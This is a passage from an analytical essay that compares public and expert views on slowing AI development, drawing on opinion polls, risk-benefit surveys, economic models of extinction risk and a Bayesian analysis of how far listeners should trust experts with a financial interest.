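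Brauner and colleagues also fitted one model to both groups together, with a term for group membership. In that model, the public rated AI about 4 points higher than the academics did at equal perceived risk and benefit. They treated the group term as evidence that the two groups trade off risk and benefit differently, but it can't show this because it only raises or lowers one group's ratings by a fixed amount.

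The sample limits how far these results apply. The team recruited academics through its own networks and from lists of recent authors, and let them pass the invitation on. Most worked in Germany, and 11 of the 119 reported only basic knowledge of AI. None of the questions concerned the pace of development. Calling something "useful" is also partly a value judgement. A person who cares little about efficiency will see less use in an efficient machine, so the ratings of benefit could partly reflect a difference in values.

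Job losses may be an example of this. The academics and the public gave "destroys many jobs" similar ratings for likelihood (+57 and +46) and for personal risk (+46 and +49). But the public judged the prospect clearly negative (−34), while the academics were close to neutral (+3). The academics even rated it as somewhat useful, perhaps because they were thinking of the work machines would take over.

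About 25 academics rated each scenario, so the margin of error on that 36-point difference is roughly 25 points. With 71 scenarios to choose from, a few differences this large would appear by chance. Still, this one matches Pew's finding that experts worry much less than the public about jobs.

On human extinction, by contrast, the academics were more negative than the public, rating "destroys humanity" −81 against the public's −43. Brauner and colleagues' text describes the public as the more negative group on this scenario, but their list of average ratings contradicts it. Few people can really regard extinction as only moderately bad. The public's answers stayed nearer the middle of the scale on most scenarios, possibly because some people answered an imaginary question without much thought. These data don't support the idea that the public wants AI slowed because it attaches a larger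 *H* to the same catastrophe.

### How much risk or delay would people accept?

Most polls that mention a downside of slowing AI don't say how large it would be. In January 2024 Verasight, an American polling firm, told respondents that faster AI could bring better lives and richer economies and that slower AI could reduce safety risks. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) reports that 47% leaned towards slowing, 24% towards speeding up and 29% towards neither. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that in the Gallup survey, 80% would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, 9% preferred speed and 11% were unsure. Someone who would accept a delay of six months and someone who would accept 20 years could have given the same answer to either question.

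*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, in which 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. These respondents would wait at least 10/4.5, or about 2.2, years for each percentage point of risk removed. Because the question stated the reduction in risk, disagreement about *r* should not have affected the answers much. The answers mostly reflect judgements about *H* and *C*.

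Noetel, a psychologist who helped run the survey, also reports that half of the respondents would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. A simple calculation shows how strict that is. If the catastrophe would kill everyone and a typical person has 40 years left to live, a 1% risk costs that person

0.01 × 40 = 0.4 years

of expected life. The reward is 20 years, 50 times as much. People who refuse may be thinking of their descendants, or may believe that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's life. Both are values, and the first implies a very large *H*. Or they may simply not believe that AI would deliver the reward.

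Some of the other answers look less like considered trade-offs. Delays of 50 years also had majority support, and people who back 50 years nearly as readily as ten may be expressing a general wish for safety. Similarly, 94% said AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, but the question didn't ask them to give anything up for that safety, so they had little reason to ask for less. In the same article, Noetel argues for rules specific to AI and compares the public's wishes with experts' forecasts of risk. The comparison shows how far the danger experts expect exceeds what the public would tolerate, but not whether experts would tolerate more, because the survey did not ask them.

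Economists instead assume a set of values and calculate how much a society with those values should pay to avoid a risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and can give up consumption to avoid a risk of extinction from AI. Even when the risk never rises above about one in a million, the planner would give up a substantial share of consumption if the planner is patient and AI brings fast growth. Fast growth increases the amount worth giving up because extinction would then destroy a more valuable future.

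Impatience has a large effect in such models. Economists express it as the yearly rate at which a planner discounts future welfare. If welfare is the same every year, an endless future is worth 20 years of present welfare (1/0.05) at a rate of 5%, and 500 years (1/0.002) at a rate of 0.2%. To reduce the chance of extinction by one in a thousand, a planner using the 5% rate would give up 0.02 years of welfare, about a week, while a planner who agreed on all the facts but used the 0.2% rate would give up six months. If the public is more patient than AI experts, it should be willing to wait longer for safer AI, but no survey has compared how patient the two groups are.

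### Telling values from beliefs

All of these results are hard to interpret because people's values and beliefs shape each other. In Brauner and colleagues' data, members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see much less benefit (a correlation of −0.64). The correlation was weaker among the academics (−0.30). The same inverse pattern appears in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a companion study of the German public, and in older research on other technologies. One explanation is that people first like or dislike a technology and then adjust their view of its risks and benefits to match. Someone who dislikes AI because it threatens a way of life may therefore report a high risk, which a researcher would record as a belief even though it reflects a value.

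Survey answers that seem to express values can also reflect beliefs about what AI will do. In April 2026, American voters thought by 56% to 21% that AI hurt job creation more than it helped, and by 42% to 27% that it hurt the national economy (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). When a voter who holds these views tells a pollster that safety matters more than economic growth, they sound willing to sacrifice growth, but someone who expects AI to damage the economy doesn't expect to lose growth by slowing it.

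Surveys can partly address this by asking about likelihood, severity and policy separately, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues did in 2023. Researchers can then compare voters and experts who gave the same ratings for likelihood and severity. If the voters still chose a slower pace more often, the cause must be something other than their view of those harms, such as lower hopes for AI or a different attitude to delay. A sample of 118 experts is too small to make this comparison well.

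Another approach is to state the facts in the question and ask only for the preference. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than people at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted AI and a human to read them together, and 3% wanted AI alone. This seems to show a preference for human involvement whatever the facts, although the question didn't say how accurate the two would be together. People who thought a doctor would catch some of the AI's errors could have chosen the combination for accuracy alone.

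A choice experiment would go further. Researchers would show people pairs of plans for AI and vary at random how far each plan cuts the risk of catastrophe and how many years it delays the benefits. Suppose that the appeal of a plan is

β × (points of risk removed) − γ × (years of delay).

Then β/γ is the number of years a group would wait to remove each point of risk. If the public's figure were 3 and the experts' were 1, the public would support a four-year delay to remove two points of risk and experts would oppose it, even though both had read the same numbers. The plans would also need to say what people lose by waiting, or respondents would guess based on their own hopes for AI.

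Respondents may not accept the risk figures given in a survey question. A person who thinks the risk is 30% might answer with that figure in mind even when told to assume 5%, and a person who thinks it is zero might not take the question seriously. Researchers can ask people for their own estimates beforehand and ask afterwards whether they found the scenario believable. If the difference between the public and experts disappears among respondents who found it believable, the two groups probably want much the same things but disagree about the facts.

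## Does distrust of interested experts explain the gap?

An engineer who owns shares in an AI company has a reason to call AI safe whether or not it is. Listeners who know this may give the engineer's word little weight. They would then keep a higher estimate of the danger than experts do, even if they shared the experts' values.

### What an interested expert's word is worth

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is dangerous, and asks an expert who has nothing to gain either way. If AI is safe, this expert says "safe" 90% of the time. If it is dangerous, the expert misses the danger and says "safe" 20% of the time. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the listener's estimate after hearing "safe":

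(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09.

The top line is the chance that AI is dangerous and the expert says "safe", and the bottom line is the total chance of hearing "safe". Hearing "safe" lowers the listener's estimate of the chance that AI is dangerous from 30% to 9%.

An interested expert says "safe" more readily, in 95% of safe cases and 80% of dangerous ones. The same calculation gives

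(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.27.

The listener has heard the same answer but has almost no reason to change their mind, because this expert would probably have given it whether or not it was true. This holds even if the listener thinks the expert is sincere, since people who spend years building something may come to believe that it is safe. It would take about nine such experts, each judging independently, to reassure the listener as much as one disinterested expert does. Nine colleagues at one company would not be enough, because they don't judge independently.

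If the interested expert warns of danger instead, the estimate rises to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.63.

This expert's reassurance lowers the estimate by 3 points, and their warning raises it by 33. A warning from the disinterested expert would raise it further, to 77%, because that expert is much more likely to report danger when it exists. So a warning against an expert's own interest is much stronger evidence than the same person's reassurance, but it can be weaker evidence than a neutral person's warning.

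The example also shows a limit to what distrust can explain. The listener who heard the interested expert say "safe" ended with an estimate of 27%, slightly below the starting point. Discounting an expert's view keeps people near the estimate they already had and can't push it upwards. If the public began by worrying more than experts, discounting explains why the experts didn't reassure them, but not why they were more worried to begin with.

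Distrust of what AI companies do can also increase worry. Someone who believes that these companies cut corners will expect more accidents, whatever the companies' scientists say. This raises *r* directly if a slower pace would leave more time for checks. Pollsters have asked mostly about this kind of distrust, and much less about whether people believe what AI experts tell them.

### How far do people trust AI companies?

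In 2026, 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). In March, 76% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, and 12% said businesses were. Both questions cover every business that uses AI, so a respondent may have been thinking of a bank or an insurer.

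The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% of respondents to the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. In August, CNBC asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine technology executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reports that 69% did not trust Sam Altman, 70% did not trust Elon Musk and 71% did not trust Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%.

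British evidence is thinner. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons told YouGov they did not like the big AI companies. Disliking a company is slightly different from disbelieving what it says, although the two probably go together.

Differences between groups in the United States are consistent with distrust leading people to want a slower pace. Republicans were the most trusting political group in Gallup's polling, at 35%, and they are also less likely than Democrats to say AI is developing too fast. Trust among adults under 30 fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Adults under 30 were also more concerned about the pace than those over 60 in AP-NORC's September poll, though polls of volunteer online panels have found the opposite.

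Trust has also risen and fallen with opinion of AI itself. It improved between 2023 and 2025, while the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% to 31%. In 2026 trust slipped and that share rose to 39%. Distrust of business may have made people think less of AI, or bad news about AI may have hurt both trust in business and opinion of AI.

### Do distrustful people want AI slowed?

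The most direct evidence comes from the 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed. They measured trust in AI companies by asking whether people trusted the companies, trusted the makers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) to put safety over profits, and trusted an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions. They estimated how support for slowing varied with trust among people of the same age, gender, income, politics and so on. The table shows the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each attitude.

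| Attitude | Without perceived risk in the model | With perceived risk in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Trust in governments | +0.23 | +0.16 |
| Perceived risk | not included | +0.49 |

Trust predicts support for slowing quite well. Demographics and exposure to AI explained 8% of the variation in support. Adding the three kinds of trust raised this to 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

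The figure for companies halves when the model includes perceived risk. This is consistent with distrustful people wanting AI slowed partly because they think careless companies make it more dangerous. But the trust and risk questions partly overlap, because someone who doubts that creators can control future versions of an AI is expressing a belief about risk as much as a lack of trust. The survey also asked everything at once, so people who simply dislike AI could have given negative answers throughout.

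Even if distrust of companies makes people favour slowing AI, it can explain the gap only if the public is more distrustful than experts are. McClain and colleagues report only a small difference in Pew's 2024 surveys, where 59% of the public and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

A rough calculation shows how little that difference could do. If confidence follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, 59% and 55% put the average member of the public about 0.10 standard deviations below the average expert. In Bullock and colleagues' data, the correlation between trust in companies and support for slowing was −0.41 before any adjustment. The difference in confidence would then go with

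0.10 × 0.41 ≈ 0.04

standard deviations more support for slowing, which is less than 2 percentage points. The calculation combines two surveys with different questions and assumes that trust affects experts' opinions as it affects the public's. Still, it would have to be too low by a factor of ten before distrust of companies' conduct could account for half of a 35-point gap.

Distrust of testimony could still matter more than this, because the public depends on testimony more than experts do. An expert can inspect a system and form a view without taking anyone's word for it, which a truck driver mostly can't do. If the driver discounts what experts say, the gap will persist even if the driver and the expert think equally badly of the companies. But Bullock and colleagues did not ask whether people believed AI scientists, and neither did Gallup, Quinnipiac, CNBC or Reuters/Ipsos in their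 polls.

### Do experts' employers affect their opinions?

Discounting experts' views makes sense only if their interests affect what they say. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. The two groups had similar confidence in government, so company experts are not just more trusting in general.

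For *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed members of the Society of Toxicology and the American public about the risks of chemicals, and found a similar split among the toxicologists. Those who worked in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did, although they all had access to the same published research.

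Both results could instead arise because people choose their employers. A researcher who thinks AI companies are reckless is less likely to join one and more likely to leave. Suppose a company employs 100 experts, half of whom doubt that the industry behaves responsibly, and 18 of the doubters resign. The share of doubters falls from 50% to 39% (32 of 82), although nobody has changed their mind. Jacob Coxon and Jeffrey Ladish, who both left Anthropic, would have moved the figures in this direction.

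Company experts may also have more reason for confidence because they see safety work that is not published in journals. But they see the commercial pressure too, and one company employee whom Pew interviewed doubted that responsibility counted for much when companies decided what to pursue and how quickly to release it. Researchers could separate the effects of interest and inside knowledge by surveying the same experts before and after they change jobs. If interest shapes opinion, people should become more confident in the industry after joining a company.

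A listener has some reason to discount company experts under either of the first two explanations. If their pay influences them, each individual opinion is suspect. If they chose their jobs because they already trusted the industry, each opinion may be sincere, but someone who listens only to company staff will not hear from people who doubted the industry.

Experts' employers seem to matter much less to their opinions of the technology. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents in universities and industry gave the same median risk of extinction. Self-interest may affect how experts judge their employers more than how they judge AI. However, the survey reached few staff at the leading companies, and comparing experts by employer can't detect an interest that the whole field shares. Professors also gain grants, students and standing as AI grows. Specialists in AI's dangers may have the opposite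 interest, because alarm brings them attention and funding.

### Does hearing from experts change minds?

Evidence from economics suggests that expert opinion may not close the gap. In *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (2013), Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared the answers of a panel of leading academic economists with those of a representative sample of Americans. The share agreeing with a statement differed between the two groups by about 35 percentage points on average. The difference was largest on questions where the economists agreed most with one another. Telling members of the public what the economists thought did little to change their answers.

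Distrust of interested experts is only one possible reason. Most of those economists had no obvious financial stake in questions such as whether a carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. Sapienza and Zingales suggest that people doubt the unstated assumptions behind economists' answers. An economist may favour a carbon tax assuming that the government will spend the money sensibly, and a voter may accept the economics but not believe that the government will do so.

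Experts' views on the pace of AI include assumptions about how companies and governments will act. A researcher who is content with rapid progress may assume that companies will test their systems properly, or that governments will help workers who lose their jobs. A member of the public who expects neither could believe everything the researcher says about the technology and still want its development slowed.

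The study shows only that expert opinion can fail to persuade, and it concerned economics. A comparable experiment on AI could give people otherwise identical statements, randomly varying whether the statement reassures or warns and whether the speaker is a company scientist or a university professor. If people discount interested experts in the way the Bayesian example implies they should, the company scientist's reassurance should have much less effect than the professor's, but the company scientist's warning should still have a large effect.

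### The warnings of September 2026

A rough version of that experiment occurred in September 2026, when several AI executives called for a coordinated slowdown in their own industry. The Straits Times reports that 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about these calls. If people treated the calls as warnings against the executives' own interests, worry about AI should have risen sharply.

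Very few pollsters asked the same question before and after. Reuters/Ipsos did, and the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. But with samples of about 1,300, chance could produce a difference of nearly 4 points, and the question doesn't mention slowing AI. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described worry as growing after a week of warnings, but that finding doesn't measure support for slowing AI either.

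The share saying AI is moving "too fast" differed by only a point between Pew's February poll and AP-NORC's late September poll. Setting aside the differences in wording, sampling error leaves room for anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 4. No pollster seems to have asked people both shortly before and shortly after the executives spoke whether AI should be slowed. The polls therefore rule out a large jump in the "too fast" share, but they can't show whether support for slowing rose by a few points.

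People's beliefs could change a lot while the poll results change only a little. Suppose that people favour slowing whenever they think the chance of danger is above 25%. If the interested expert's warning raises a listener's estimate from 30% to 63%, that listener favours slowing both before and after. The same warning would raise a 5% estimate to 17%, which is still too low for that listener to favour slowing. Only people who started between about 8% and 25% would change their answer, and there may not be many of them.

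People also heard other executives say the opposite. TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg thought competition and liability gave each company enough reason to act safely on its own, and that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, saw no need for new regulations. A careful listener would give Huang's reassurance little weight, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies run their systems on. In the Bayesian example, hearing an interested expert say "safe" lowers the listener's estimate of danger only from 63% back to 59%. But President Trump also called the warnings a hoax, and many of his supporters may have trusted him more than any executive.

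### Marketing, capture or sincerity?

A warning about AI is evidence of danger only if the speaker would be less likely to give it if AI were safe. Within days of Dario Amodei's essay, Olson (2026) argued in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people really trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* lists three motives that cynics attribute to the companies: to sell a product by making it sound powerful enough to kill everyone, to draw attention away from present harms such as plagiarism, and to have governments shut out competitors because only a few large companies seem safe enough to build AI (regulatory capture). Huang hinted at a fourth motive when he said that a "doomsday narrative" should not relieve anyone of existing liability law.

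Suspicions like these reduce what a warning is worth. Suppose the interested expert still warns in 20% of dangerous cases, but the chance of free publicity leads them to warn in 15% of safe cases instead of 5%. The listener's estimate then rises from 30% only to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.15) ≈ 0.36,

where it had previously reached 63%. Since this expert's reassurance is worth almost nothing either, the listener learns little from them whatever they say.

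The public seems to be less cynical than this. Public First's September poll for Politico asked people in six countries whether staff at AI laboratories believe that AI will kill everyone or are using the warnings as marketing. Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*, reports that in all six countries, including Britain and the United States, more people thought the warnings were sincere. Trump voters were more likely than Kamala Harris's voters to call them marketing. The question was about employees, so it doesn't show that people believed the chief executives. A month earlier, most young Americans had said they distrusted those executives. People can also think a warning is sincere but wrong.

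Astral Codex Ten argues that all three stories of a corporate plot are clearly false. One argument is that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried. Even if every executive is insincere, a listener can rely on the outsiders instead.

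It also argues that the executives held these views before they had anything to sell. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in 2013. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a 2015 essay, as TimesLIVE notes. Marketing can't explain statements that old. But executives who sincerely fear AI can still choose when to warn about it, and which remedies to propose, based on what suits their company.

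The evidence is mixed on whether the speakers lost anything by issuing the warnings. Business Today's *Machine vs. man* (2026) reports that many investors sold shares after the calls for a slowdown, while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. A nervous market would lower the price the companies could expect, so the warnings are hard to explain as a plot to raise it. Altman also conceded that safety measures have "significant costs", according to Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Neither fact rules out regulatory capture. For example, a rule requiring every developer to host independent evaluators would cost a small company a larger share of its income than it would cost OpenAI.

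The financial sacrifice is clearer when employees resign. Astral Codex Ten reports that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares, and that Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Few people would do this for publicity. If an employee would resign and warn in 10% of dangerous cases but only 1% of safe ones, a resignation and warning would raise a listener's estimate of the chance of danger from 30% to 81%. Such a warning shows that the employee is sincere, and their access to the technology is some reason to think they are well informed, but they can still misjudge the future.

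### The public distrusts government too

One objection to the whole explanation is that Americans have no more confidence in government than in companies. McClain and colleagues found that 62% of the public and 53% of experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. If the 62% and 74% figures describe the same population, at least 36% of Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI but have little or no confidence that it will do so effectively.

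People who have little confidence in either companies or the government may still be consistent in wanting regulation. Someone who believes that companies left alone would stop one dangerous system in ten, and that a government regulator would stop three, has good reason to want the regulator. People may also doubt the government because it has done so little. And an official who doesn't understand AI will block some safe systems and approve some dangerous ones, while a company that profits from a product will tend to err towards releasing it.

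Many people who are optimistic about AI also want it regulated more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 43% of people who expected AI to have a very positive impact thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 83% of those who expected a very negative one. The optimistic group contained only about 90 people, so its true figure could be more than ten points higher or lower.

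The objection does show that the public doesn't distrust only people with a financial stake. In Bullock and colleagues' data, trust in governments and trust in AI companies had a correlation of 0.68, so people who distrusted one tended to distrust the other. Taken alone, trust in governments went with *less* support for slowing (−0.28). It went with more support only when comparing people with equal trust in companies and in AI systems, and that link was weak (+0.09) on the one question that asked directly about trust in governments. Much of the apparent distrust of AI companies may therefore be distrust of powerful institutions in general.

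General distrust could still lead people to favour slowing AI development. Rapid development under good supervision appeals to people who believe the supervisors will be competent. People who trust neither companies nor officials may see delay as the only protection left, although someone would have to enforce a delay too.
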